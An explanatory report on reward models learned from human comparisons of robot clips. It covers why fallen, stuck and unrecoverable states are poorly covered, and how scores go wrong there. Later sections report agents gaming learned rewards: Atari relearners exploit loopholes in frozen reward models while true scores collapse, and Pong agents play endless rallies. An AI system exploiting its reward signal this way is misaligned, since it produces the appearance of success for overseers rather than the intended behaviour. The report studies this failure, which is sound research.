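# Agents trained on human feedback in states their overseers rarely see: falls, dead ends and unrecoverable failures

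## How a reward is learned from short clips, and what counts as a failed state

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an agent on people's judgments of its behaviour instead of a measure of success written by a programmer. To teach a simulated robot to walk, for example, people watch pairs of short clips of the robot and pick the better clip in each pair. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict their picks, which lets it score every moment of the robot's behaviour. Training then adjusts the robot's controller to raise the total score.

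Suppose this robot trips and lands face down, in a pose that almost none of the clips contained. The reward model still outputs a score, because a neural network outputs a number for any input. But nobody has judged whether drawing up a knee is better or worse than lying still, so the score, which is the only training signal, is mostly an extrapolation from other poses.

### The basic terms

*Part 1* of OpenAI's introduction to reinforcement learning defines a *state* as a complete description of the world at one moment. For a simulated robot, that can be a list of joint angles and velocities. An *observation* is a partial description, but most papers use the two terms loosely and the difference matters little here. An *action* is what the agent does at one time step, such as the force it applies at each joint. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. The robot's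 policy is its controller, which is a neural network in all the work below.

An *episode* is one run of the policy from a starting state, which produces a sequence of states and actions. Before the next episode can begin, a *reset* has to return the agent and its surroundings to a starting state. Resets take almost no effort in a simulator, but on a physical robot a person often has to tidy up after every attempt. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) set out to reduce this manual work.

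At each step the agent receives a *reward*, a number that rates the current state and action. Training raises the sum of these numbers over time, usually with a discount on later ones:

return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.995, a reward 100 steps away counts about 61% as much as the same reward now, and one 500 steps away about 8%. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 200. Because later rewards count too, a few seconds of low reward can be worth accepting if higher rewards follow, as when the agent gets up off the floor.

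### The 2017 procedure

Researchers had trained agents on human comparisons for years, mostly on small problems. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the approach work with neural networks on simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and on Atari games. In their system three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts in the simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the sum of the scores that the reward model gives.
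2. The system cuts pairs of clips out of this behaviour and sends them to a person, who compares them.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far, and its new scores go back to the first process.

Each clip lasts 1 to 2 seconds. For the robots it was 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 time steps depending on the task. The person can answer that one clip is better, that the two are equal, or that they cannot tell. The system discards the "cannot tell" pairs, so they do not affect the learned reward.

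The step from comparisons to scores uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into a scale. (Elo ratings in chess rest on the same idea: the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other.) Write R(A) for the sum of the reward model's scores over all the steps of clip A, and R(B) for the same sum over clip B. The model's predicted probability that a person prefers A is

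P(A preferred) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)].

Fitting the reward model means choosing the network's weights to minimise the cross-entropy loss, summed over all comparisons in the dataset:

loss = − Σ [ μ(A)·ln P(A preferred) + μ(B)·ln P(B preferred) ].

The label μ(A) is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if they chose B and ½ if they called it a tie; μ(B) is 1 − μ(A).

In an invented example, the robot takes two clean strides in clip A, while in clip B it totters and sinks onto one knee. Each clip has 15 time steps. The current reward model gives A an average of 0.2 per time step and B an average of 0.1, so R(A) = 3.0 and R(B) = 1.5. Then P(A preferred) = 20.1 / (20.1 + 4.5), or about 0.82. If the person picks A, this comparison adds −ln 0.82 ≈ 0.20 to the loss, and training slightly raises the scores in A and lowers those in B. If the person picks B, it adds −ln 0.18 ≈ 1.70, and training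 adjusts the scores in the opposite direction, more than four times as strongly. If the person calls a tie, training moves the two sums closer together.

(The actual system assumes in addition that people answer at random 10% of the time. That turns the 0.82 into about 0.79 and keeps every prediction above 0.05, so a single slip of the finger cannot drag the scores very far.)

This loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score the network gives doesn't change the predicted probabilities for clips of equal length. The comparisons therefore don't fix a zero point. They can show whether lying on the floor is worse than the things people compared it with, but not whether its score should be negative. Christiano and colleagues deal with this by shifting and scaling the scores to have mean zero and a constant spread.

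Second, a comparison judges a whole clip, while the policy trains on single steps. In the example, all 15 steps of clip A get the same push, including any in which the robot did something useless. Only many overlapping comparisons can show which steps deserved the credit, and a rare state, which appears in a handful of clips at most, gets few of them. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) argues that this mismatch between clips and steps still hampers current methods. It avoids the problem by updating the policy on whole segments, and reports better results than existing approaches on simulated manipulation and locomotion.

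The experiments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* favored clips over single frames, which would have needed many more comparisons for the same result. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. People needed a moment to understand even a short clip, so the team chose the shortest length at which this moment no longer took up most of the evaluation time.

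The system trains an ensemble of reward models, three in these experiments, each on a different random draw from the same comparisons, and averages their scores. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs from the policy's latest behaviour and shows people the ones on which the three predictions differ most. This *ensemble disagreement* serves as a rough measure of uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues call it a crude approximation, and in some of their tasks it gave worse results than picking pairs at random. They add in a footnote to the published version of their paper that the two clips in a pair almost never start from the same state, so a person may well see a fallen robot next to a walking one but will almost never see two ways of going on from the same fall.

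With 700 human comparisons per task, agents came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robot tasks. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each. People spent 3 to 5 seconds on an average comparison, and each experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time. They gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interaction with its environment. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the work, reports that a one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, using under an hour of a person's time and about 70 hours of simulated experience.

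That ratio is the method's achievement, but it is also where the problems discussed here start, because the reward on the other 99% of the experience is a prediction. The researchers took some care with these predictions, and kept collecting comparisons throughout training because a reward model fitted only to early clips went badly wrong. They also switched off the rule that ends an episode when the robot falls, so a fallen robot stayed in the simulation and the reward model had to score it.

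*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robot behaviour, still describes learning from trajectory comparisons in terms of this procedure. The basic unit is still one judgment on a pair of segments. Of the later work the survey lists, PEBBLE needs fewer human labels because it rescores stored experience each time the reward model changes, and B-Pref replaces the people with simulated judges that make controlled mistakes.

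### Failed, stuck and unrecoverable

"The robot has fallen" covers several situations that call for different remedies, and the literature uses terms for them inconsistently. This report uses the following definitions from here on.

- A **post-failure state** is any state that comes after a task has gone wrong, whether or not the agent can still recover.
- A **stuck state** is one that the agent's current policy does not leave, although another policy might.
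- An **unrecoverable state** is one from which no policy can return to the normal working states without outside help.

Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) define the last of these formally in *When to Ask for Help*. They treat two states as connected if some policy has a non-zero chance of getting from one to the other, and call a state *irreversible* if it lies outside the connected set of states that contains the starting states. Their standard example is a robot arm that pushes an object off the table. Further training cannot help because the arm cannot reach the floor, so a person has to put the object back. Whether a state is irreversible depends heavily on the agent's body. A robot on wheels with a longer arm could pick the same object up off the floor itself.

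(Other papers draw the line elsewhere. Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, call an outcome irreversible when the *goal* is out of reach. Usually the two definitions agree. They come apart in a small grid world that Eysenbach and colleagues built, with two goal squares, one of which the agent cannot leave again. An agent on that square has succeeded at its task and still needs a reset.)

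A humanoid robot that looks helpless on its back can often get up. In *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots*, He, Dong and colleagues (2025) worked with the Unitree G1, a medium-sized humanoid that comes with a hand-designed routine for getting up. The routine can raise the robot from its back on firm, flat ground, but it does not work when the robot is face down. In real-world trials on six kinds of ground, including wet grass and snow, the researchers' learned policy rolled the same robot over from its front 98.3% of the time. It got the robot up from its back 78.3% of the time, compared with 41.7% for the maker's routine. A G1 lying face down was therefore stuck only because of the maker's routine, since its motors and joints were capable of the movement.

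Statistics on falls therefore need careful reading. He and colleagues cite the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition for rescue robots, where 26 of 46 trials included a fall and 25 of those falls needed a person to help. In those 25 cases the controller failed to get the robot up, but the figure doesn't show how many of the falls were unrecoverable in the strict sense.

The robot that keeps pushing against a wall is the clearest example of a stuck state, since a single step backwards would free it. *ROOF* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar case, in which a G1 robot falls underneath furniture. If the robot tries to stand up in its usual way, it drives its torso into the tabletop, and pushing harder makes matters worse. One of the paper's additions was a penalty for high force at a joint that barely moves, to discourage this kind of pushing. In simulation, beneath plates that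 the robot could lift but not slide aside, the full policy recovered in 88.5% of trials, compared with 18.9% for a policy trained without a reward for making room. The robot and the plates were the same in both cases, so in roughly 70 of every 100 trials the weaker policy was stuck even though there was a way out. On the physical robot, the full method succeeded in 95 of 150 attempts, and it is again unclear what kind of failure the other 55 were.

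Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoachSI*, measured stuck states more directly, using two robot policies that follow written instructions in simulated kitchens. They counted a robot as stalled when it had completed no new part of its task for 320 steps, collected 500 such moments, and let the same policy continue from each of them six times. In 97% of these continuations, the robot made no further progress. They then replaced the overall instruction ("pick the croissant and place it on the pan, then turn on the stove") with the correct next step alone. The share of continuations that completed that step rose 4.6-fold, while rewording the original instruction made almost no difference.

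The gain of 10.5 percentage points brings the new share to around 13%, which is less impressive than the multiple sounds. Still, it is enough to prove that, in the states where the intervention worked, the robot could do the next thing but did not under its usual instruction. The experiment leaves open whether a better policy would get out of the remaining states.

In all of these cases, one successful recovery proves that a state is recoverable, but no number of failed attempts proves that it is unrecoverable, because the definition covers every possible policy. Eysenbach and colleagues accept this limitation and declare a state irreversible after a set number of failed attempts to return.

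A person can't tell from a clip of a second and a half whether an agent can recover, because the clip shows only a posture and a little movement, not what happens next. Automatic scores can also miss whether recovery is possible. Chowdhury and colleagues describe planners that rate a plan by how close it ends to the goal, so an agent that has fallen through thin ice near the goal can score better than one that is walking safely around the ice. Most policies trained for recovery also have no explicit measure of how close the robot is to an unrecoverable state, according to *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026).

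### Coverage

*Active Coverage for PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines *coverage* as how widely data are spread across the possible states and actions. Here, it means how well the states in a dataset represent the states in which a reward model or policy will be used.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) uses a standard measure of how well a dataset covers a policy's behavior, the concentrability coefficient. For each state and action, the relevant ratio is the share of time the policy spends there divided by the share of the dataset that comes from there. The coefficient is the largest of these ratios, and it is small when the data cover everything the policy does. Suppose a robot's policy spends 5% of its steps face down, and one of the 1,400 clips in the 700 comparisons for one task shows a robot face down. The ratio is then 0.05 divided by 1/1,400,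 or 70. With no such clip, it is infinite. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of theoretical guarantees for learning from limited data, reports that no method can guarantee improvement from a fixed dataset alone if the data omit some states that the best policy visits.

That theorem does not apply directly here, because it concerns agents that cannot gather new experience. The same survey notes that an agent free to act can create its own coverage. The robots of Christiano and colleagues were free to act, and the learning algorithm had data on their falls. But the robots could not create human judgments of their behavior, and the reward model scored over 99% of that behavior without being trained on it. Coverage of the states people compare can therefore be poor even when coverage of the states the policy visits is excellent.

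The comparisons do contain some fallen robots. For the simulated robots, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy at the start of training. That policy moves the joints more or less at random, so a walking robot under it presumably spends much of its time on the ground. But neither random movement nor trained walking is likely to produce clips of a robot halfway through getting up, which is a state any recovery has to pass through. He and colleagues' G1 robot needed about six seconds to stand, four times the length of a 1.5-second clip, and its torso had to tilt further down for part of that time.

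The rest of this report is about what score the reward model gives in states that the comparisons hardly cover, and what the agent then does.

A wrong score does not always keep a robot on the floor. Suppose the reward model gives 0 per step for lying still and 1 for walking, and getting up takes six seconds at 20 steps per second. With γ = 0.995, walking from then on is worth about 110 as seen from the floor. The 120 steps of getting up would have to score below −1.2 each, on average, before lying still became the better choice. That is a large error, because getting up would have to score further below lying still than walking scores above it. A much smaller error is enough if the reward model also rates lying still nearly as highly as walking, because the robot then gains little by standing. According to OpenAI's announcement, agents learned from human feedback to recover from crashes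 in Enduro, a car-racing game.

A robot can fail to get up even if its reward is good. He et al. wrote their reward for getting up by hand, with terms for height, upright posture and standing on both feet. A policy trained on it in a single stage, with all the speed and force limits a real robot needs, never learned to stand. It found the movement only when they added a first stage without those limits. To show that missing comparisons keep an agent down, one has to rule out the possibility that it never found the way up by trial and error.

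## Why human comparisons contain few failed states

A fallen robot appears in the reward model's training data only if the robot falls, the simulation keeps running after the fall, a clip includes that moment, and the person who sees the clip gives an answer that the system keeps. Failed states are lost at each step, and these losses matter more because each comparison needs two clips.

### Counting the pairs

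Suppose 2% of clips show a fallen robot and the system draws both clips of every pair at random. The chance that a pair contains one fallen and one upright robot is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 3.92%. The chance that both robots have fallen is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. On average, 700 comparisons would include about 27 fallen-upright pairs and 0.3 fallen-fallen pairs. There is a 76% chance that they would include no fallen-fallen pair.

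The reward model can learn from the 27 mixed pairs that falling is bad, but it can learn hardly anything about which fallen position is better. Comparisons can rank two things that nobody compared directly, as Elo ratings do for chess players who have never met, but only if the two have different results against other opponents. If the upright robot wins every mixed pair, a robot flat on its face and a robot already on its hands and knees have the same record.

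The number of fallen-fallen pairs grows with the square of the share of fallen clips:

| Clips that show a fallen robot | Fallen-upright pairs in 700 | Fallen-fallen pairs in 700 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 | 0.07 |
| 2% | 27 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 126 | 7 |
| 50% | 350 | 175 |

Anything that halves the share of fallen clips therefore leaves only a quarter of the pairs that could rank one fallen position above another. (Many systems choose pairs by ensemble disagreement or by closeness to the current policy instead of at random, which changes these counts.)

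### Skilled policies and fewer questions

A policy that has learned to walk falls less often than one that hasn't, so clips from late in training show fewer falls. By then the system also asks fewer questions. In the robot experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the comparisons that followed the initial quarter from the untrained policy arrived at a falling rate, which after T time steps had dropped to this fraction of its starting value:

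2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

The rate of questions halves after 2 million steps and falls to a tenth of its initial value after 18 million. In a run of 20 million steps, half of the questions would come in the first 4.6 million. The aim was to have a usable reward model from the start and still collect some labels as the agent reached new states.

This schedule puts most of the questions where falls are common, so it probably raises the total number of clips showing falls. But it makes falls by a skilled policy scarce. A robot that trips at full speed may land in positions that a robot crumpling on its first step never reaches, and the finished policy will have to recover from those full-speed falls.

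On the Atari games, the system trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, to give new ones enough weight. By the end of a run with 5,500 comparisons, it had dropped all 500 that came from the untrained policy. Contractors also worked at uneven rates, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that this concentrated the labels in narrow parts of the state space.

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), the benchmark with simulated judges, compared a schedule with a constant rate of feedback to one with a falling rate and one with a rising rate. Neither alternative brought a large gain on most tasks. However, the comparison used average return, which depends mostly on what the robot does in ordinary states.

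### Resets and rescues

Many simulations end the episode as soon as they detect a failure, which is called early termination. In the benchmark from *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025), a four-legged robot's episode ends when any part of it other than a foot touches the ground. A clip from such a run can show the robot falling, but not what it does on the ground afterward.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) explains that training episodes end if the simulated quadruped flips over, because the robot has difficulty recovering and continuing would collect "junk transitions". The quadruped is a modified version of one in the DeepMind Control Suite, a widely used collection of control tasks. Ending the episode is sensible if the only aim is to walk, since thousands of steps of thrashing would use computing time. But the reasoning is circular, since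 the policy gets no practice at recovery because it is bad at recovery.

Neither of these two projects asks people for comparisons. They show the kind of run from which the clips would come if someone added human feedback to a standard simulation. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem on their robot tasks by switching early termination off. (What termination does to the policy itself is a separate matter.)

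On a physical robot, a person often steps in before a failure happens. In *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026), an operator watches a robot arm learn three tasks, including pressing a bell from above. If the arm comes in from the side, it can tip the bell over. When the arm drifts towards an unsafe position, the operator takes control and brings it back. The system then stores the operator's action as preferred and the policy's proposed action as rejected.

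These records improve on the 2017 pairs because they contain two ways of continuing from the same state. But the arm never carries out the rejected action, so the data doesn't show its consequences. Each rescue adds a judgment about a state close to failure but prevents the states that would have followed. If the operator always intervenes in time, the policy gets no experience with a bell lying on its side.

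### Pairs without an answer

People see some failed states that never enter the comparison data, because the system discards pairs that the person can't compare. How often this happens depends partly on the instructions. Christiano and colleagues warned their contractors that the pendulum task would produce many ties, where the pendulum had fallen, and many "can't tell" answers, where it was off the screen. The system kept the ties. For the Atari games, they asked people to avoid "can't tell" unless they were truly confused.

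Lee and colleagues built this behaviour into one of their simulated teachers. Each teacher is a program that knows the task's true reward and answers from it. There are six, and all but the first depart from perfect answers in one way:

- **Oracle** always picks the clip with the higher total reward.
- **Stoc** picks at random, with the probabilities of the Bradley-Terry model.
- **Mistake** gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
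- **Myopic** gives more weight to the end of the clip, by multiplying the reward by 0.9 for every step further back.
- **Equal** calls a tie if the two totals are close.
- **Skip** discards the pair if both totals are low.

Write R\*(A) and R\*(B) for the true reward summed over each clip. The skip teacher discards the pair if

max[R\*(A), R\*(B)] < δ, where δ = 0.1 × (H/T) × (average return of the current policy).

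H is the length of a clip and T is the length of an episode, so the threshold δ is a tenth of the current policy's average reward over the length of one clip. On the quadruped task, a clip has 50 steps and an episode has 1,000, with at most one point of reward per step. δ is therefore 0.5 when the policy averages 100 points per episode and 3.5 when it averages 700. Because the threshold rises as the policy improves, the teacher may discard a pair late in training that it would have answered earlier.

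Only one clip in a pair has to meet the threshold, so a pair with one fallen agent and one upright agent is normally kept. Pairs in which both clips show failures are dropped, and these were already the rarest.

The rule rests on Lee and colleagues' assumption that a person would want to discard a pair in which neither clip shows the desired behaviour. Experiments with real people suggest a somewhat different habit of giving up when two clips look alike. In *DAPPER* (2025), participants called around 60% of pairs indistinguishable when the two behaviours were very similar. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *CLARIFY* that people answered more often and more accurately when the true returns of the two clips were further apart. Their simulated teacher therefore skips a pair when the difference between the returns is small, however good or bad both clips are.

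Two robots lying on the floor would usually fail both tests. But a robot that is halfway up, compared with one lying flat, may clear the bar in the first test and may earn enough extra reward to count as clearly better in the second.

People leave many comparisons unanswered even on an easy task. When Mu and colleagues asked labellers to compare clips of a simulated walker, the labellers gave a preference for 53% of the pairs selected by an existing method and 63% of those selected by a method called CLARIFY. CLARIFY also uses the skipped pairs to train a network that places clips close together if people couldn't tell them apart. It then uses the distances between clips to pick pairs that are easier to judge, which would tend to steer later questions away from pairs of similar-looking falls.

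Annotators' answers may also be wrong. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, asked five students with no background in robotics to compare clips of a one-legged robot learning to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with a reward function written by experts, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Backflips are an unusual task, and disagreeing with the experts' function isn't always a mistake. Still, with a similar error rate, a reward model would learn almost nothing from a single comparison of two clips in which the robot has fallen.

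### What a short clip leaves out

Because a short clip doesn't show what happens next, two robots lying face down may look identical even if only one of them is about to get up. The contractors in 2017 were told to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", so the right answer for such a pair was a tie.

In the instructions for the Atari games, the player's character dying during a clip is definitely bad, but if the character is already dead when the clip starts, the contractor can treat the clip as average play. This makes sense in a game that soon restarts by itself. Under the same rule, a contractor would judge a robot's fall as bad but could treat a clip of the robot lying on the floor afterwards as average.

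The robot instructions were better suited to recovery. For the four-legged "Ant", contractors were told to prefer upright robots and, if neither was upright, the one with the higher centre. For the Hopper and the Walker, they were told to judge movement to the right first and use height to break ties. Under these rules, a contractor could rank two fallen robots even from a short clip, and a robot pushing itself up would beat one lying flat. On the Ant, human feedback significantly outperformed answers computed from the true reward, apparently because contractors preferred robots that stood upright.

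So people can give useful judgments about fallen robots if someone tells them what to look for. Height is an imperfect guide, though. He and colleagues' humanoid tilted its torso down to stand, and raters judging by height could prefer a clip of a robot lying still to a clip of that movement.

A longer clip would show the whole movement, and there is some evidence that longer clips make good use of limited human feedback. *LEMUR* (2026) reports that the amount of behaviour each question covers matters significantly more than which clips the system selects. Selecting the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large was only modestly better than choosing at random. But Christiano and colleagues found that once clips are long enough to understand, judging time grows roughly in proportion to their length. If clips covered a six-second recovery, people could make perhaps a quarter as many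 comparisons in the same number of hours.

### The failures that do get in

The 2% in the pair-counting example is for a fairly competent policy. If half of the clips from the untrained policy show a fallen robot (an invented figure, but not an extreme one), the first 175 comparisons of a 700-comparison run contain about 44 pairs in which both clips show a fallen robot. The 0.3 pairs from the example are negligible by comparison.

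However, few of these pairs would include a robot getting up. If one in fifty of the fallen robots is pushing itself up, fewer than two of the 44 pairs would compare a rising robot with one lying down. Lee and colleagues argue more generally that an untrained policy's random actions cover the states poorly and produce no coherent behaviour, so a teacher can't convey much by comparing them. PEBBLE, the strongest method in most of their tests, therefore first trains the agent without human feedback, rewarding it for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. This should bring more unusual postures into the first clips.

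The more serious evidence against the idea that comparisons between failures are essential comes from the skip teacher, which discards them. On the quadruped task, Lee and colleagues found over ten runs per condition that agents did better with the skip teacher than with the Oracle, which answered every question. The skip teacher did not provide extra labels elsewhere to compensate, because each skipped pair still counted as one of its questions.

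Cheng and colleagues later repeated the comparison with three methods: PEBBLE, their own method RIME, which filters out labels that look wrong, and an earlier one called MRN. These are the average returns on the quadruped task over five runs, with standard deviations:

| Method | Oracle | Equal | Skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 620 ± 194 | 743 ± 107 | 776 ± 66 |
| RIME | 678 ± 33 | 784 ± 57 | 756 ± 116 |
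| MRN | 683 ± 182 | 667 ± 298 | 653 ± 151 |

The skip teacher helped two of the three methods, but the differences are uncertain. PEBBLE's gain of 156 points is about 1.7 times its standard error. On the simulated walker, the two teachers gave nearly the same results with every method.

A plausible explanation for the gain is that the Oracle is too precise. It picks a winner even when one clip earned 0.3 points and the other 0.2. The label doesn't record how narrow the win was, so training pulls the two scores apart just as it would for a walking robot and a fallen one. The Equal teacher also avoids these forced choices, by calling a tie, and it helped the same two methods by a similar amount. If so, the benefit comes from avoiding exaggerated labels, and it gives no reason to think that information about failures is useless.

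(Mu and colleagues report that skipping *lowered* the performance of a standard reward model. They used the other rule, which drops pairs with similar totals, and a fixed dataset. Their main results also set that model beside an agent trained on the true reward, and not beside the same model with every question answered, so they don't isolate the effect of skipping.)

The quadruped result is also evidence about recovery, because getting up is part of the task. *local dm control suite*, a copy of the Control Suite's documentation, describes the walking task as "self-right the body then move forward at a desired speed". *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) explains that the reward multiplies a term for being upright by a term for forward speed. Falling doesn't end the episode early, and a robot that stayed on its back would score close to zero. PEBBLE's robots averaged 776 out of 1,000, so they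 must usually have got onto their feet, even though their teacher had not ranked the worst clips against each other. The 2023 project treated flips by a version of the same robot as junk.

So an agent can learn to get up without comparisons between its worst states, but this task is a favourable case. The robot is expected to be off its feet often, so the clips should contain plenty of examples. The reward also rises gradually as the body turns upright, and the threshold is low, at 3.5 points out of 50 for a policy that averages 700. A clip of a partly upright robot can meet it, and the teacher will then rank that clip correctly against one of a robot on its back. A person who dismissed every pair without a walking robot would discard far more pairs, including those that show that being partly upright is better than lying down.

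Average return also gives little information about falls that happen later in an episode. A robot that got up quickly, walked well, then fell at step 900 and never got up again could still score close to 900.

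## What a reward model predicts where comparisons are missing

Suppose a robot has only three positions, upright, kneeling and face-down, and each clip shows only one of them. In the pair count above, about 27 of the 700 comparisons had one fallen robot and one that had not fallen. Say 20 of these pair an upright robot with a kneeling one, and 7 pair an upright robot with a face-down one. People preferred the upright robot every time, and nobody compared kneeling with face-down.

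Let u, k and f be the reward model's scores for clips of the upright, kneeling and face-down robot. The 27 comparisons contribute

loss = 20·ln(1 + exp(k − u)) + 7·ln(1 + exp(f − u)).

Lowering k or f always reduces this loss, so training keeps lowering both. But no term in the loss compares k with f. With u = 0, the scores k = −10 and f = −20 predict every answer with over 99.99% confidence, and so do the same scores swapped.

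*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) shows that, in general, the best-fitting scores diverge to infinity if one group of items won every comparison against the rest. If no chain of wins leads from either of two items to the other, the fitted probability that one beats the other is "arbitrary", meaning that any value from 0 to 1 fits the data equally well. The second case applies to the two fallen positions, because neither ever won and so no chain starts from either.

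### What settles the order instead

Regularisation, a penalty on extreme scores or weights that limits overfitting, can settle the order. If we fix u at 0 and add k²/2 + f²/2 to the loss, the loss is lowest when kneeling scores about −2.1 and face-down about −1.4. The model then ranks a robot flat on its face above one on its knees, and predicts that 68% of people would agree, only because kneeling robots appeared more often and so lost more often.

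(*Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models* describes a related fix from statistics. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014), to give its full title, adds a small artificial amount to the records of wins and losses, so that a unique solution always exists. That gets rid of the infinite scores, but adds no information about which position people would prefer.)

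*STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) addresses the runaway scores by softening the labels. Its method trains on labels of 1 − ε for the preferred clip and ε for the other, instead of 1 and 0. The loss is then smallest when the preferred clip's score leads by ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 for ε = 0.1, and any larger lead increases the loss. In the three-state example, both fallen positions end up 2.2 below upright, however often people saw each, so they are now tied instead of arbitrarily ordered.

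STAR works well by the usual measures. It softens the labels and keeps the policy close to actions that the stored experience supports. On a simulated cheetah-running task with 100 comparisons from a simulated judge, it earned 714 points with both components, 609 without the softened labels, and 492 with neither. Two earlier methods overestimated the future reward from the states they visited by 32% and 25%, while STAR overestimated it by 7%. Overfitting also seems to decrease with more feedback, since tasks with 1,000 or more comparisons did best with a smaller ε. None of these figures separates failed states from ordinary ones.

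The order also depends on which shared features the neural network relies on, because it doesn't store a separate number for each position. If it relies mainly on torso height, it predicts all 27 answers, since upright robots are highest, and it ranks kneeling above face-down. It could instead rely on how fast the joints move. If the upright robots are walking, the kneeling ones are still and the face-down ones are thrashing about, this also predicts all 27 answers, but it ranks face-down above kneeling.

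Extrapolation can also help. When a feature changes smoothly between lying and standing, comparisons of half-upright robots carry over to positions that nobody compared. This may have helped PEBBLE's quadruped learn to right itself.

With enough comparisons, the answers alone would show how the two fallen positions rank. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) cites the standard theorem that the fitted scores converge to the true ones as the data grow. A kneeling robot would occasionally beat an upright one, and a face-down robot would do so less often. But a position whose true score is 5 below upright wins only about once in 150 comparisons. If people answer wrongly one time in 20, as the 2017 system assumes for very unequal pairs, their errors would far outnumber those wins. One direct comparison of the two fallen positions would be much more informative.

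### Too high, equally low, or in the wrong order

For the agent, it matters a great deal how the scores of failed states go wrong.

If the reward model scores a failed state too high, the agent seeks it out. Zhu and colleagues show how this can happen with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first option with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. There is a 0.27 probability that the third option wins that single comparison. If it does, fitting drives its score towards infinity, and an agent that maximises the score always picks it and receives a reward of 0. Zhu and colleagues propose gradually replacing the labels with the model's own predictions, so that rare comparisons barely move the scores. This protects against an unlikely answer but leaves the rarely compared option near its initial score.

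Ward, Belardinelli and Toni (2022), in *Argumentative Reward Learning*, found a similar error in a maze. A reward model fitted to 100 human comparisons predicted 80% of held-out preferences correctly. But it also gave high rewards for moving down near the starting point, and the policy trained on it learned only to move down. Such a policy soon gets stuck in a walled maze, and this problem was not apparent from the reward model's 80% accuracy.

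If all failed states score equally low, the agent learns to avoid falling, but once it has fallen, the reward doesn't guide it back up, because being halfway up scores no better than lying flat. Standing scores higher, but the agent can learn this only after it has stood up at least once by chance. He and colleagues' humanoid failed to learn to get up in a single stage of training even with a reward for height, so an agent without one is unlikely to succeed on a hard task.

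If the reward model ranks failed states in the wrong order, the agent may settle in a bad one. For example, the scores from the regularised example can be used as rewards per step: 0 for upright, −2.1 for kneeling and −1.4 for face-down. Suppose the robot takes 120 steps to get up, all of which count as kneeling, and then stays upright.

| Discount factor γ | Return for staying face-down | Return for getting up |
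|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −140 | −147 |
| 0.995 | −280 | −190 |

At 0.99 the robot does better by the learned reward if it never gets up. At 0.995 the same wrong order does no lasting harm, because the benefit of standing counts for longer. (Adding a constant to all three scores would change neither result, as long as a fall doesn't end the episode.)

*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lowers the discount factor in states where an ensemble's estimates of future reward vary most, to guard against learned rewards that are too high. This could backfire if those states include fallen positions, because the agent would give less weight to future rewards just where getting back up requires a period of low reward.

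### Agents trained on a finished reward model

Christiano and colleagues had people compare clips only at the beginning of training, and the resulting agents did poorly. In Pong, they sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. Such a rally is a stuck state, since a different policy could win the point.

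Their explanation is that the policy visits different states as it learns, so a reward model fitted to the early ones captures only part of the true reward. Maximising that part can lead to bizarre behaviour. An agent new to Pong loses nearly every point, so the early clips presumably showed many lost points and few wins. The reward model would have learned from them that losing a point is bad, but would have had little basis for scoring a rally below a win.

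Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, took reward models from successful runs, froze each one, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The frozen models did not give significantly better results than models still being updated in any of the nine games, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. Results were much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The new agents found loopholes in the reward models, and their predicted reward rose while their game scores collapsed.

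McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied such failures in more detail. They call the agent that trains alongside the reward model the *sampler*, and the new agent that trains on the finished model the *relearner*. Their main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. A simulated judge compared 2,000 pairs of 50-step clips, choosing between the clips in each pair with Bradley-Terry probabilities based on the true reward. The researchers kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied the sampler's total training, up to 8 million steps. For each amount of training, they made ten reward models and trained five relearners on each.

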